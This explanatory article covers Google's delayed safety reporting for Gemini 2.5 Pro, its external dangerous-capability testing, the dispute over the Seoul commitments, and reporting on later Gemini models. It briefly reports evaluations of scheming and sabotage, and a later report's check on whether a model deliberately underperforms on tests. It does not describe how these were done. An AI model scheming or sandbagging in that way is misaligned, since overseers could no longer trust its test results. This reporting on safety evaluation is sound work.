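Google paid the groups for their time and gave them access to 05-06 in Google AI Studio "for a number of weeks". The access was "black-box", so they could send prompts and read answers but not inspect the model's internal workings. They could turn down or switch off the safety filters, but only as far as AI Studio already allowed. They did not test the final version.

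The groups designed their own methods, wrote their own reports and gave Google their raw data. Google's experts then rated how serious the findings were and noted whether any of them crossed a CCL. The public got only Google's summary, which names none of the groups:

| Domain | What the testers did | What Google reported |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Gave the model goals that required deception, scheming or sabotage | Scheming ability similar to that of other models, and too weak for catastrophic harm |
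| Cybersecurity | Simulated company networks, software flaws and attempts to trick users | A "capable model", markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Chemistry and biology | Had experts play attackers and use the model to plan a mission, then graded the plan | Detailed and often accurate information, but steps too general to enable an attacker |
| Radiological and nuclear | Probed the risks with single questions and longer conversations | Accurate answers without enough technical detail to act on |
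| Society | Tested responses to harmful requests about democracy and radicalisation | No findings, only that Google had shared them with the relevant teams |

The chemistry result matters most because Google's own published evidence on chemical weapons consisted of multiple-choice scores. The outside experts tested whether someone could turn the model's answers into a workable plan, which is much closer to the actual risk.

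The cybersecurity summary is less useful. It contains no figures and compares the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro rather than 2.0, so readers cannot use it to check independently whether the model crossed the alert threshold.

The outside testers' assessment of radiological and nuclear risks is somewhat more reassuring than Google's own. Google's experts had found some answers "potentially actionable" in "particular domains", which they did not name. The two groups may have asked different questions, but Google did not discuss the difference.

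It is also unclear whether any government tested the model. Google described its general process as engaging outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body", for models with new capabilities or large improvements. Gemini 2.5 Pro presumably qualified. But in its account of the external testing, Google mentioned only civil society and commercial organisations. It did not name the government body or attribute any finding to it.

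### How far the report met the April criticism

In April, critics objected that Google had published too late and in too little detail, with no results from its Frontier Safety Framework tests and no mention of outside testing.

With the longer model card, Google had already answered the objection about the framework results. The May version reported which alert threshold the model had passed and that it had reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). The June report updated the scores, and the cyber scores deserved attention, but neither conclusion changed.

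The report answered the objection about outside testing more fully than the others. Google now explained how the outside groups worked and roughly what they had found. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, which covers the role of external actors, did not require Google to name the groups. The passing reference to "a government body" is harder to defend, because the paragraph specifically includes governments among those actors.

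The answer to the complaint about detail is more mixed. In April, Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that experts thought the lack of key details made the model's risks difficult to assess. Gülen was writing about the first model card but called it a "technical report", so readers can easily mistake the April criticism for a verdict on the June document.

Google had already addressed much of this complaint in the longer card. In June, it added the numbers of attempts, the RE-Bench method and the external findings. It still did not publish the threshold scores or any human results to compare with the weapons tests, so readers have to trust Google's judgement that the model was below the CCLs.

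No later document could answer the objection about timing. Google kept to the schedule it had announced in April, but the public had been using the model for 34 days when Google published its first dangerous-capability results, and for 84 days when it described the external tests. The only version Google named as having gone to the outside testers was 05-06, which came out six weeks after the first release, so their findings on it could not have informed the March decision to release the model to the public.

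## How the delay was judged, and how Google reported on later models (June 2025 to 2026)

The critics who continued the argument after June paid little attention to the technical report itself. PauseAI, an activist group that wants to pause development of the most powerful AI models, linked to the report at the end of a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* and commented only that Google had still not named its outside testers or said whether governments were involved. In a web version of the same analysis, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI announced a protest for 30 June and said it expected more than 100 people.

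Press coverage later that summer gave the report even less space. TIME's August article on the dispute did not mention it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) gave it one sentence and misdated it to late June. Neither article mentioned the higher cyber scores or the outside testers' findings.

### The open letter of August 2025

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties had signed it, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

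The signatories called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without safety details a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected that the first model card had no real detail on external evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether UK AISI had tested the model. According to Nolan, they asked Google to do three things:

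- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible
- commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports on all future releases
- name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, and say exactly when they did so

The request about deployment addressed the "experimental" label. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published a safety report because the model was labelled experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for production. She also described experimental releases as limited and meant for collecting feedback, although Google had opened this one to all free users of the Gemini app days earlier.

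Under the policy Doshi described, a model that never leaves the experimental stage might never get a card. This seems to have happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro, from the previous generation. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, has no card for it, and Google notes below the list that it released the model only experimentally.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers including UK AISI had checked Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that the outside experts included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Neither detail was in any of Google's reports. TIME did not report the date the institute got access or any of its findings.

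### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I, under which companies assess a model's risks before deploying it. As evidence, it cited that Google published its first safety document almost a month after the release and did not mention external testing in it. This evidence is indirect because paragraph I covers assessing risks, not publishing the results.

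Google had told Fortune (2025) that it tested the model before release, and nothing public contradicts this. But Google mentioned only routine safety checks, and its reports give no dates for the dangerous-capability tests. The statement is therefore good evidence that Google assessed some risks before deployment, but weak evidence that it had tested whether this model could help with weapons or hacking.

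Some critics took UK AISI's late access as a sign that nobody outside Google had tested the model before release. That is plausible but unproven, since Google disclosed the timing only for UK AISI. Google mentioned external testers in its 28 April model card, eight days before it released the 05-06 version, so some of them may have started testing on an earlier version.

Still, much of the point of having a government institute test models is to influence release decisions, and it cannot do that if it receives a model after release. Under Paragraph I, companies are to consider external results only "as appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to them. Google therefore probably did not violate the paragraph's wording, but it fell well short of the paragraph's evident purpose.

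The pledge to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations is harder to apply because it sets no deadline. Sceptics of the letter pointed out that Google did eventually report. They also worried that a launch-day deadline would lead companies to rush their evaluations and safety staff to prioritise the wrong work, so they preferred a deadline about a month after launch. Some doubted that public release was the right trigger, since much of the risk may come from models that companies use internally.

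Supporters of the letter replied that a promise to inform the public naturally means informing it in time to be useful, and that if Google wanted two months to do so, it could have said so when it signed. They also argued that public releases were where outsiders could hold the company to account, because the promises concerned those releases. Some cared about the late publication mainly because they saw it as a sign that Google had not tested thoroughly before release. At least one sceptic later accepted that Google had, on balance, not fully complied over Gemini 2.5, but cared little about these particular commitments.

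The worry about rushed evaluations is a good reason for a future rule to allow some delay, but it does little to excuse Google's. Measured against a one-month deadline, Google's first dangerous-capability results were a few days late and its account of the external testing almost two months late. Google had also never said it needed more time to finish testing.

Another objection to the letter was that Meta and xAI did worse. By late August, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for Deep Research, as long as Google took to publish its first card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too, but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind's London headquarters was close by. It is fair to consider other companies' records when deciding whom to criticise,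 but they don't affect whether Google kept its own promise.

PauseAI's most direct charge was that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outside actors, by not stating whether governments were involved in testing. The group wrote that none of the reports up to June stated this. PauseAI overlooked that Google, in the technical report, described its general process as including "a government body". Paragraph VIII covers a company's process for assessing its models and does not clearly require a separate account for each model, so "explicitly" is too strong.

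But the passage explains very little. Readers of the technical report could not have learned that the institute tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, or that it did so after the release. This is the best supported of PauseAI's charges. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, similarly says in its entry on the Gemini app that Google mentions external raters but does not name them.

### Reporting on later models

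Google had begun to report faster before the letter came out, so the letter cannot have caused the change. On 1 August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, and published the framework results the same day. Neither TIME nor Nolan mentioned this.

| Model | Google's first framework results | Where | Alert thresholds reached |
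|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 April 2025, 34 days after release | Second model card | Cyber uplift |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, the day of release | Model card | Cyber uplift; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025, the month of release | Separate report | Cyber uplift |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026, the month of release | Model card | Cyber uplift |

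The Deep Think results were more worrying than those for 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model's knowledge of some weapons scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. It released the model anyway, with an internal safety case and extra mitigations such as monitoring for misuse and action against abusive accounts.

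Readers could learn of that decision the same day, though some will find it more troubling than a late report. The case shows that a company can publish before it has settled every question. In November, Google said further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL.

That answer appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists November 2025 as the date of both the card and the model's release. According to one assessment in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Google "did better" than with 2.5 because it provided safety results with the public release.

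Google also said it now runs its early warning evaluations for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and repeats them for later versions that are materially more capable. With Gemini 2.5, it had drawn confidence from its tests of the previous generation. The new policy applies whether or not a model is generally available, which is close to what the parliamentarians had asked for on deployment.

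The outside testers worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro that Google considered similar to the final one, and their findings informed its decision about the CCLs. Google called the testers only "third party evaluator(s)" in its summary of the weapons tests. In a post on 11 December about its expanded partnership with UK AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

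The November report also drew on an outside randomised trial, run by Panoplia Laboratories, that involved Gemini 2.5 Pro. Novices attempted laboratory tasks related to a biological threat, some with the help of language models and others with only the internet. This tests the danger more directly than grading a model's written answers. Google had only preliminary results, and they arrived long after it had released 2.5 Pro.

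Faster publication did not make Google's conclusions easier to check. In 2025 it had argued that 2.5 Pro was below the cyber uplift CCL because the model failed many of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them. Google had by then added 13 harder challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was still below the CCL. Harder tests are a sensible response when a model has solved almost all the old ones, but Google had also rewritten the CCL. The earlier definition referred to a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, and the new one to enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

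The same revision affected the weapons results. Deep Think had reached the old alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did better on some biology questions but did not reach the new threshold. Google wrote that the revised framework reflects real-world harm more accurately. That may well be true, but readers can't tell from the two results how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the changed definitions.

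With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google went back to putting the results in the model card and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 equals the human reference solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one problem, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human solution. Google wrote that the average was still below its alert threshold, but did not disclose the threshold. It also returned to the claim, softened in the June 2025 report, that "we can assume" models developed before the next tests will stay below a CCL. The card does not mention external testers.

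Google reported much more extensively on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It published a model card on 13 October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described its approach to the model's safety the same day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although the model was automating some parts of it.

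Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in stages. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 28 October that only selected cybersecurity defenders would have access at first, while Google collected feedback and improved its safeguards. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 10 November. In March 2025, by contrast, Google had gathered feedback from the general public on an experimental model.

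### Legal duties on timing

Miller had told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that he wanted regulation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now sets a publication deadline, which the Seoul text lacked. Since 1 January 2026, developers of frontier models have had to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

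The law has no general exemption for experimental releases, but it does not cover giving a model to others mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company might argue that a public preview qualifies for this exclusion, though that would be hard to argue for a model in a free app with hundreds of millions of users.

Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a full report by the time they put a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions if they supply an interim report. They agree to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no deadline for publication.
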